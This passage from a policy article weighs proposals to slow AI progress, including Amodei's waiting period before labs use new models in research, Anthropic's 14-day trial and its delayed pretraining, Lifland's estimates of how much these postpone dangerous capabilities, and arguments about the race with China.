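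In Lifland's model, the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. A law that started a year later, or covered only big improvements, would achieve less.

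At first, the delay is roughly as long as the wait because researchers keep working, but with AI that is two or three months out of date. As AI does more of the research and progress accelerates, being two months behind presumably sets research back further, which would explain the longer delay to the second milestone.

Testers could use the waiting period too. Suppose four models arrive in one month and two in each of the next two months. With 90 days for the reviews and the same assumptions as before, the agency would need about 16 testers, compared with 24 under a 30-day limit. But Amodei's rule restricts research use and wouldn't by itself stop a company from selling the model on the first day. The rule would help testers only if they also had immediate access to the model and the company didn't keep changing it.

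Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone. Lifland estimates that following it throughout the coming acceleration would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research qualifies. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions, unlike a government that saw only finished models.

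### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company might extend the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

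Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying pretraining by six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate depends on the assumption that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay. Its researchers can still run experiments, improve their training methods and use existing models to help them. When pretraining starts in January, the new model benefits from what they learned, so the company recovers most of the lost time. Stopping all research for six weeks would presumably cause a much longer delay.

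Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The model also forecasts a kind of AI research that has barely begun, so the exact number of days deserves little confidence. The general point, that delaying one stage of development matters much less than delaying all of it, is far more plausible.

Amodei called the six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a six-week delay may make Anthropic lose customers and prestige but make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The extra security work may be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon.

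Outsiders cannot confirm the length of the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn. The delay gave government testers only a little more time to prepare.

All these measures fall well short of what Amodei has said would help. In September he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland thinks many years are needed. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

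### The case against slowing

Amodei rejects a pause. He thinks it would be impossible to arrange and also undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. The lost benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A slowdown that delayed a medical advance would also harm people, though they would be as hard to identify beforehand as the victims of an AI disaster.

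Many critics doubt that developers would go along with a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one because Elon Musk would never take part. Musk later backed the call Amodei made in a September essay, but he hasn't had to delay a model because of it. Others worry that strict rules would protect established companies from new competitors.

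The most common objection is competition with China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". If he is right, the 3.5 to five months of delay that Amodei's waiting period might cause would use up a large part of that lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this arithmetic is misleading because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. They train on the models' answers and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too, though how much is uncertain.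 Limits on American computing power would still shrink the lead.

It is also unclear how far ahead the US would need to be before it could slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, put this question to people in Washington, and none of them had a clear answer. Without one, officials can always say the country should get further ahead first.

Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure the benefits of slowing outweigh the costs, especially if the government regulates badly. They recommend steps that would be useful either way, such as requiring companies to reveal more about automated AI research and improving the government's ability to understand it. On that view, hiring testers now makes sense even for someone who opposes a slowdown, because the government would need them to decide whether one had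 become necessary.

Holding back finished models for longer testing may be the easiest form of delay to defend. According to ChinaTalk, it would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese developers would also have to wait to learn from new models. It would give testers more time with each model and reduce the number of staff they need in a busy month. But it wouldn't slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the developer could keep using the model in-house during the delay.
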